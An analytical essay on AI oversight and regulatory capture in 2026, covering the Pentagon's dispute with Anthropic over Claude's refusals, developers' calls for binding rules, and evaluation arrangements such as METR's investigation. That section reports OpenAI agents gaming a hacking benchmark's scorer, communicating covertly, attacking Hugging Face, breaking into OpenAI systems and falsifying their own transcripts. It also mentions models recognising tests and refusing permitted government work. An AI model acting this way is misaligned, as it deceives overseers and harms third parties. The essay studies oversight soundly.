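On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department of War in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current overseas operation. The Department was therefore "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". The majority concluded that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Henderson dissented, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

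The worry about refusals was reasonable up to a point. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits in the Department's own contract and couldn't see how the military used the model. The Department could also have run Claude on a thousand practice missions and counted the refusals. Such a test can't rule out a refusal in a new situation, for Claude or any rival model. Barring Anthropic left the Department with suppliers who objected less, but gave it no evidence that their models would be more predictable in a war.

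The more uncertain the Department was about Claude, the stronger its legal case for excluding Claude became, so the system's opacity hurt its developer. Uncertainty had also helped the agency when the Supreme Court deferred to nuclear regulators in 1983, but that agency wanted the technology to go ahead.

### Developers ask for binding rules

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to give the government more power over AI companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had previously supported only disclosure laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and badly aimed rules might have missed them. He now wanted mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that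 failed, but it could act only on those four risks, and the law would have to guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic had an obvious reason to want this condition, having just learned from its dispute with the Pentagon what officials could do to a company they disliked, although Amodei didn't connect the two when he set out the proposal.

Amodei compared the system to the way the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. Engineers understand why a wing holds, so they can predict from a few tests how it will behave in untested conditions. Testers can't do that as confidently with a language model, which may also detect that it is being tested. A state veto can still stop models that fail, but it offers much less assurance about those that pass.

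In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators at every leading developer, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally reaching an agreement with authoritarian governments.

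Sacks answered that developers don't need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) recounts in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He is right that a single company can slow down without permission, but its rivals would overtake it if it did so alone. Amodei had written that some kinds of agreement between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

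Critics on the left objected instead to the influence of AI companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that he should not set the pace, because every proposal benefited Anthropic and the company could drop any that got in its way. Karpf preferred that the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law more aggressively. He was less fair in saying that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block releases. But that doesn't affect Karpf's main objection, which is that someone can be honest and well informed about a danger and still be the wrong person to decide how much of it everyone else should accept.

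On 30 November, two months after the companies' voluntary White House accord and with no new law expected soon, several developers spoke out within hours of each other. Amodei proposed legally requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and letting the government block training as well as release. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They warned, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

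This opacity differs from the kind that interpretability researchers study. Researchers might one day explain every weight in a model and still be unable to follow its plans, much as a beginner can know all the rules of chess and not see why a grandmaster sacrificed a bishop. Better interpretability tools would therefore not necessarily resolve OpenAI's worry, which is why it proposed to limit the gap in ability.

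In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) quotes two principles from OpenAI, which call for "evolving limits" on how far AI can exceed human ability and for developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. He considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company didn't propose where to set the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower number is better. Language models have long been better than people at guessing the next word, so perplexity can rank models but can't show by itself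 how far one exceeds human ability. Downes is right about the statement as it stands, though a legislature could turn it into a real limit by filling in the missing numbers.

Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," but that small firms with custom models cannot.

### Testing the capture charge

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires policy to shift towards the industry and away from the public interest. Congress had passed nothing, so at the federal level Sacks can only be describing attempted capture. A company attempting capture should behave differently in some ways from one that is sincerely worried.

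| Evidence | If the aim is capture | If the concern is sincere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the rules | Rivals, especially small ones, can't afford them | They fall mainly on the most capable models |
| Content of the rules | The company already complies, and complying protects it | Some would restrict the company more than it restricts itself |
| Control | Decisions stay with the company | Someone else can overrule it |
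| Actions | Warnings cost it nothing | It accepts delays and lost business |
| Disclosure | It publishes what makes it look careful | It also publishes what embarrasses it |

Lobbying records are of limited use here because American companies must report how much they spend and which bills they discuss, but not what they asked for. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported spending about $3 million for 2025, while Meta reported more than $26 million. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation shows that the company really wants regulation, which both explanations predict. Brockman, by contrast, had helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that began with over $100 million and opposes separate state laws on AI. This is in some tension with the statement he signed in November, although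 someone can oppose separate state laws and still want a shared limit.

State bills are more informative. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to weaken an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, by removing penalties for companies whose models had not yet harmed anyone. A company trying to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask for that, though one that wanted lenient rules might. Anthropic did support SB 53, but that bill can't have burdened start-ups much, because its revenue threshold exempts them from the main duties.

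Sacks has a better case against a federal bill that he says Anthropic wrote. In an October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies". But he objected that it covers any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he considers this about one-hundredth of the computation used to train the leading models. Outsiders mostly have to guess how much computation those models used, so the true gap may be smaller.

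The cost of reaching the threshold is easier to estimate. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^25 operations take about seven million chip-hours, which cost roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can already afford this, and if the price halved every year, it would fall below $2 million in three years. Suppose that testing and audits then cost $20 million a year. That would be less than 0.05% of Anthropic's annual revenue of over $47 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $40 million a year.

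But a low threshold doesn't prove a bad motive. The EU's AI Act uses the same one, and safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Most of Sacks's objection would disappear if Anthropic agreed to add a revenue threshold like California's, though his charge would become more plausible if it refused without a good safety reason.

Other parts of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A company seeking regulation to protect itself would ask for the opposite on both points. However, Amodei wants liability to depend on fault, as it mostly does now, and did not propose strict liability, which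 would cost Anthropic more. Mowshowitz agrees with him on lawsuits and state powers but finds Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

The companies' actions are also mixed evidence of voluntary restraint. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up nearly half its lead. He said no security incident had forced the delay. OpenAI's pause in September, which it says came "at a real competitive cost", followed the escape of one of its agents, so it is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint.

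Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, far short of the 60 to 90 days it wants in law. The two positions can be consistent, because a wait sets a company back much more when its rivals don't share it. Suppose one company finishes a model on 1 January and a rival finishes on 1 March. If both must wait 75 days, they can start using their models on 17 March and 15 May, and the leader is still two months ahead. If only the leader waits, the rival can start on 1 March and gets about two weeks ahead. The legal wait would therefore slow everybody while protecting whoever is in front, which in late 2026 was arguably Anthropic, though a sincere company in the lead would propose the same rule.

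Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company went public. The shares may have risen for other reasons, but investors can't have expected the delay to cost the company much.

The Pentagon dispute is the clearest case of Anthropic taking a loss it could have avoided by giving in. It shows that the company will accept losses to uphold its principles on weapons and surveillance. But Anthropic also preferred to keep some decisions for itself because it distrusted the government making them, so the dispute is poor evidence that it is generally willing to give up control. Its record on disclosure is also mixed. The company replaced a mild account of its models' break-ins with a harsher one, but released Mythos 5.1 without first sending it to Britain's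 testing institute.

I think Anthropic's leaders are mostly sincere and that their proposals mostly suit Anthropic. Anyone drafting the law should answer Sacks's complaint about the threshold. His accusation of fear-mongering is much weaker, because agents did break into other people's systems.

### Why a motive does not settle the question

Anthropic's stake in regulation is a reason to check its claims that its models are dangerous or hard to understand, but it doesn't make those claims false.

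A developer's motives affect how much a regulator should learn from a claim that nobody can check. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. A developer with nothing to gain might give a warning in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones, so a warning should raise the regulator's estimate of danger from 50% to 90%. If the developer profits from alarm, it might still warn in 90% of dangerous cases but also in 60% of safe ones, so the same warning should raise the estimate only to 60%. Opacity makes this worse because it leaves the regulator with little evidence besides the developer's word. The developer's motives don't weaken evidence from other sources, such as the Australian government's confirmation that an OpenAI agent had exploited a real weakness in its health portal.

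A warning can be true and still make money for whoever gives it. If large models are dangerous, mandatory tests could protect the public and also drive some of Anthropic's smaller competitors out of business. Legislators could keep the protection and reduce Anthropic's gain by charging for the tests in proportion to revenue, so that the start-up with $40 million and the company with $47 billion paid the same percentage.

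Sacks also has a financial interest, as a venture capitalist whose firm invests in the kind of start-ups he wants to protect. That doesn't make him wrong about fixed costs, which anyone could work out from the bill and a few auditors' price lists.

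## Which oversight arrangements work without trusting the developer

Only people with access to an unreleased model can check what its developer says about it, whereas anyone can check Sacks's point about fixed costs. The developer usually grants that access and can withdraw it. Four questions help in judging whether an arrangement would still work if the developer had something to hide.

- Who chooses what to examine? Suppose 1% of an agent's runs contain a break-in. An examiner who picks 300 runs at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the developer picks the 300, the chance may be zero.
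- Who pays? An examiner who needs the developer's next contract has a reason to be gentle.
- Who may publish? Regulators and customers can't act on a finding that stays inside the company.
- Who can stop a release? An examiner without this power has to persuade someone who has it.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spend six days in its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

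The agents were taking a hacking benchmark, ExploitGym, in which each had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained any way other than by exploiting the specified flaw. They organised projects to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

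OpenAI largely chose what METR examined. It set the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added itself. This scope excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's fixes would work.

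OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and added 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers did not learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They also tested how complete the new set was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. An examiner who runs this kind of test has to trust the company only about the message board itself.

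METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the model a prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI could also redact METR's report, and it limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private version had over 100. METR writes that the report marks every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected "judgment calls" in the drafting. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not have had to worry about invitations.

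### Too much evidence to read

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the average was five million, reading them all at an ordinary speed would take one person about 160 years of full-time work. METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

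The analysing agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. For example, one attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and the analysing agent failed to say plainly that this was deceptive. About 5% of the attackers were also GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR was partly relying on a model to report on its own misconduct. METR saw no clear case of lying, but it isn't confident it would have noticed one.

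The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. In 96 of them, about 7%, agents replaced a command with another so that the record showed something they hadn't done. The cases METR found were all small, obvious tests of this trick. METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher, because the search missed at least one case that the researchers already knew about.

Investigators can estimate how many cases a search misses by running a second search and comparing the results. Suppose one search finds 60 cases, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second search found half of the first search's cases, so it probably found about half of all cases, which puts the total at about 100. The two searches together found 80, so they probably missed about 20. This works only if the searches fail independently. Two copies of the same model will tend to miss the same cases, which makes the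 estimate too low. METR would have been better off with a second model from another developer, but OpenAI would probably not have let a competitor see its transcripts.

The amount of evidence can also favour the company that supplies it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture" in a 2010 article on American rule-making. Agencies have to respond to every significant objection or risk losing in court, so a company gains by filing large amounts of technical material, which costs it little. Groups with small budgets drop out because they can't keep up. In a later study of 90 federal air pollution rules, Wagner and two colleagues found that industry sent about four-fifths of the comments, while public interest groups sent none on roughly half of the rules.

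A company can do this without intending to. OpenAI handed over more data because METR asked for it, and METR's report was much better as a result. But Wagner's argument suggests that the company should do more of the work of making the evidence usable. METR (2025) tried one way of doing this when it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic. It asked the company to confirm a checklist of the assumptions that mattered most to the report's argument. An evaluator can read a checklist in an hour. If the company confirms something false, a court could also hold that specific statement against it more easily than a vague impression that a reader took from 300 pages.

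### Evaluators inside Anthropic

OpenAI called in METR after something had gone wrong, whereas embedded evaluators work inside a company all the time. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law requiring leading developers to admit them, which his company, Anthropic, had already begun to do. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members used Anthropic's equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, adds that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions.

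The first results came out on 5 November and concern how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

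Readers can't check this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors, which is a reasonable aim when the subject is how to build AI faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. A second evaluator with the same evidence and different funders would reduce the need for that trust.

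METR told the public something that Anthropic had not. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version and called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference. METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

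Seven weeks before these results, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to the people it examines, and dependent on access that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The November reviews suggest that Gyges's conclusion is too strong, because METR did publish an awkward finding. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke access and that METR is small. METR's staff at Anthropic amounted to two and a half full-time people, far fewer than the examiners who had failed to question JPMorgan's risk model.

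METR's funding is mostly independent of AI developers. METR is funded by donations, refuses gifts from employees of leading AI companies, and accepts free computing but no money from the companies themselves. However, its donors include the UK AI Security Institute, which asked METR to review the institute's own July incident. The institute would have struggled to find an experienced evaluator with no ties to anyone, but readers of the review should know about the donation.

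Nuclear regulation uses a stronger form of embedding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to plant staff, and can order a reactor to shut down. Even this arrangement failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining. The NRC's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost had strongly influenced the decision.

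### When the developer hires the evaluator

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) announced a larger arrangement with a consultancy. Accenture's staff will attack new models to find weaknesses, test safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. METR, which developers do not pay, reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The evaluator that developers pay may therefore become far bigger than METR.

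Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture, the evaluator, is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Under Anthropic's own criteria, published a month later, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture appears to meet neither condition, though it is large enough to survive without this contract. Anthropic said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet. No standard specifies what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

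The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were above it. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accuracy. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and that the plants then cut their pollution.

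The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It does show that the same profession can give honest results under different terms. The Decoder, a news site, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic itself proposed something similar for a future law, a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Repeat measurements would be harder to copy for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney the next day, but two teams testing an AI model may use different instructions and get different results. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, as saying that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

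Aviation, which Amodei wants AI law to imitate, shows what can happen without such protections. The Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress gave the agency a say in who does this work.

### Government testers and the EU's panel

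Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both choose their own tests, but neither has a general power to demand an unreleased model or stop a release. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 without sending it to the British institute.

Developers cooperate with testers when both want the same thing. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. By combining them, an attacker could have taken control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. Cooperation would be harder if testers found a reason to delay a profitable model for six months.

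CAISI needs no permission to test models whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, one of these models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American superiority. The measurements may be sound, but a government that wants its country's companies to win has a reason to test foreign models more eagerly than domestic ones.

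The European Union has gone furthest in combining expertise with the power to act. The AI Act creates a scientific panel of experts who are selected by the European Commission and may not have ties to developers. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model itself or through outside experts, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

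This is the strongest design in force on the four questions, but its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, too recently to have a useful record. They are also tied to the European market. The prototype behind the Hugging Face attack was never for sale anywhere, so the AI Office would probably have had no authority over it before the attack.

### Researchers and citizens with nothing to lose

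Outside researchers can choose their own questions, find their own money and publish what they like, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. But they are legally vulnerable, because most developers' terms of service restrict attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and a company can close the account of anyone who tries. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. In 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith. That October, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such research from the law against breaking digital locks, largely because it thought the obstacle was companies' terms, not that law.

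A statute could make the promise binding, so that companies couldn't withdraw it after a bad result. It would cost little, and small firms would pay no audit fees. But it would cover only what an outsider can reach, and no OpenAI customer could have discovered the agents' message board.

Citizens can also examine a technology if experts have to answer their questions. The Cambridge board did this for recombinant DNA, and the Danish Board of Technology did it regularly from 1987. In a Danish consensus conference, about fifteen people with no stake in the subject study it over two weekends, write the questions, and help choose the experts who must answer them in public, including experts who disagree. Then they write a report. After a 1989 conference on irradiated food, the Danish parliament largely followed the panel's advice to limit irradiation to dried spices. The advice wasn't binding,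 and the government ended the board's state funding in 2011.

Such a panel would be suited to deciding how many loans a lender may wrongly refuse, or whether a 10% chance of a serious incident is acceptable. It could also ask METR and OpenAI the same question and compare their answers. It would be of little use for finding a hidden flaw in a model.

### Getting from access to influence

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US banking regulator told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", which they defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. According to the guidance, these reviewers need the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence. They may work for the bank, but their pay and promotion should not depend on the model's success. At JPMorgan in 2012, however, the traders' office could press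 the reviewers to hurry. In April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a looser version that excludes generative AI, so it gives banks little help with language models.

METR has the competence and mostly the right incentives, but its influence depends on persuasion. It has had some success, as when OpenAI produced four times as many transcripts after METR described the gaps. METR (2026) also published a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then an updated version, and expected the company to revise the public report accordingly, though changing a document is much easier than delaying a product.

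Research on regulatory capture suggests why even a well-designed check can weaken. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation without destroying it. Most real cases seem to be weak, so the sensible response is to repair the agency instead of abolishing it. In a chapter of their book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the views of people they identify with, look up to or meet socially. This kind of influence describes the risk in METR's shared building better than bribery does. In another chapter, Daniel Schwarcz examines insurance regulators that bring in consumer advocates to argue against the industry, and suggests that well-designed programmes of this kind can help. An AI regulator could likewise fund someone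 to argue that a model should not be released. At present the developer prepares most of the case and usually concludes that the model is safe enough.

### Bills and proposals

Proposals for American law differ most on what should happen after a bad test result. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require the Department of Energy to test the most advanced models. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. But the department could not block a model for failing. It would report to Congress and propose a permanent system of oversight.

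Under the plan Amodei proposed in June 2026, by contrast, the government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. Anthropic's accompanying Advanced AI Framework (2026) covers outside evaluation, disclosure and accountability to the government. According to The Decoder, its provisions include a risk report at least every six months, reports of serious security incidents within 15 days, and at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. Anthropic would let federal law override state law only if the federal law was at least as strict.

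OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that the plan gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure risk, set thresholds or create the bodies that assess models. If Congress passed the override first, states would lose their powers before the federal assessment bodies existed.

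An evaluator can be effective without the power to block a release. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but can't ground a plane or fine an airline. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the transport department, and it reports that authorities and companies act on more than 80% of its recommendations. Companies may also tell an investigator more if it can't punish them. But this arrangement works because the board can demand evidence by law and the Federal Aviation Administration can ground planes. The United States has no equivalent of either power for AI. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies systematically log incidents in which agents violate human intent and open the worst to deeper investigation. That would be a start if the law required it.

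### Objections

One objection is that the evaluators come from the companies they evaluate. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI. People who can examine a leading model have usually learned how by working with one, so a ban on former employees would leave few qualified candidates. Rules about what evaluators do next may help more. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job with a bank they have recently examined. In a 2014 study of banking careers, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more regulators moved to banks when enforcement was strict, which is evidence against the idea that they win jobs by being lenient. The study doesn't rule out the subtler influence that Kwak describes.

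More access also means more people who could leak a developer's secrets. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators at Anthropic use the company's equipment, which makes leaks less likely but may let the company see what they are looking for.

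Outside evaluation can be affordable for small firms. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about half a year of one person's work, which comes to roughly $200,000 if each costs $400,000 a year. With another $400,000 for computing, as in the OpenAI investigation, a focused review would cost about $600,000, far less than the $20 million that a full programme of tests and audits might cost. A start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend 1.5% of it on the focused review. A legislature could require small firms to undergo the focused review and large firms to undergo the full programme.

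Models also recognise tests, which is a harder problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites this as a reason to give external evaluators access during development. It adds that a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and that much depends on the company's monitoring, which no test of the finished model would reveal. Apollo gains if developers accept this, because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument. METR learned what the agents had done by reading records of their actual behaviour. A model can't avoid that kind of check by behaving well in tests, though it may tamper with the records, as some of these agents did.

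### How the arrangements compare

In the table, 2 means the developer has no control over the matter, 1 means the developer shares in it or can limit it, and 0 means the developer decides. A question mark means the terms are unsettled or there isn't enough evidence to give a score.

| Arrangement | Chooses what to examine | Pays | Publishes | Can stop a release | Missing evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
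| Government testers (CAISI, UK AI Security Institute) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | How often their results have delayed a release |
| Auditor hired by the developer (Accenture at Anthropic) | ? | 0 | ? | 0 | Standards for access and reporting; any results |
| Auditor assigned at random and paid from a pool | 2 | 2 | ? | ? | Worked for factories in Gujarat; no trial with AI |
| Embedded evaluator funded mainly by donors (METR at Anthropic) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Whether others would reach the same conclusions from the redacted evidence |
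| Outside researchers with legal protection | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | How much more they would find if companies could not suspend or sue them |
| EU scientific panel with the AI Office | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Any record of enforcement |
| Citizen panel that can call rival experts | 2 | 2 | 2 | ? | Whether it would work with a closed AI model |
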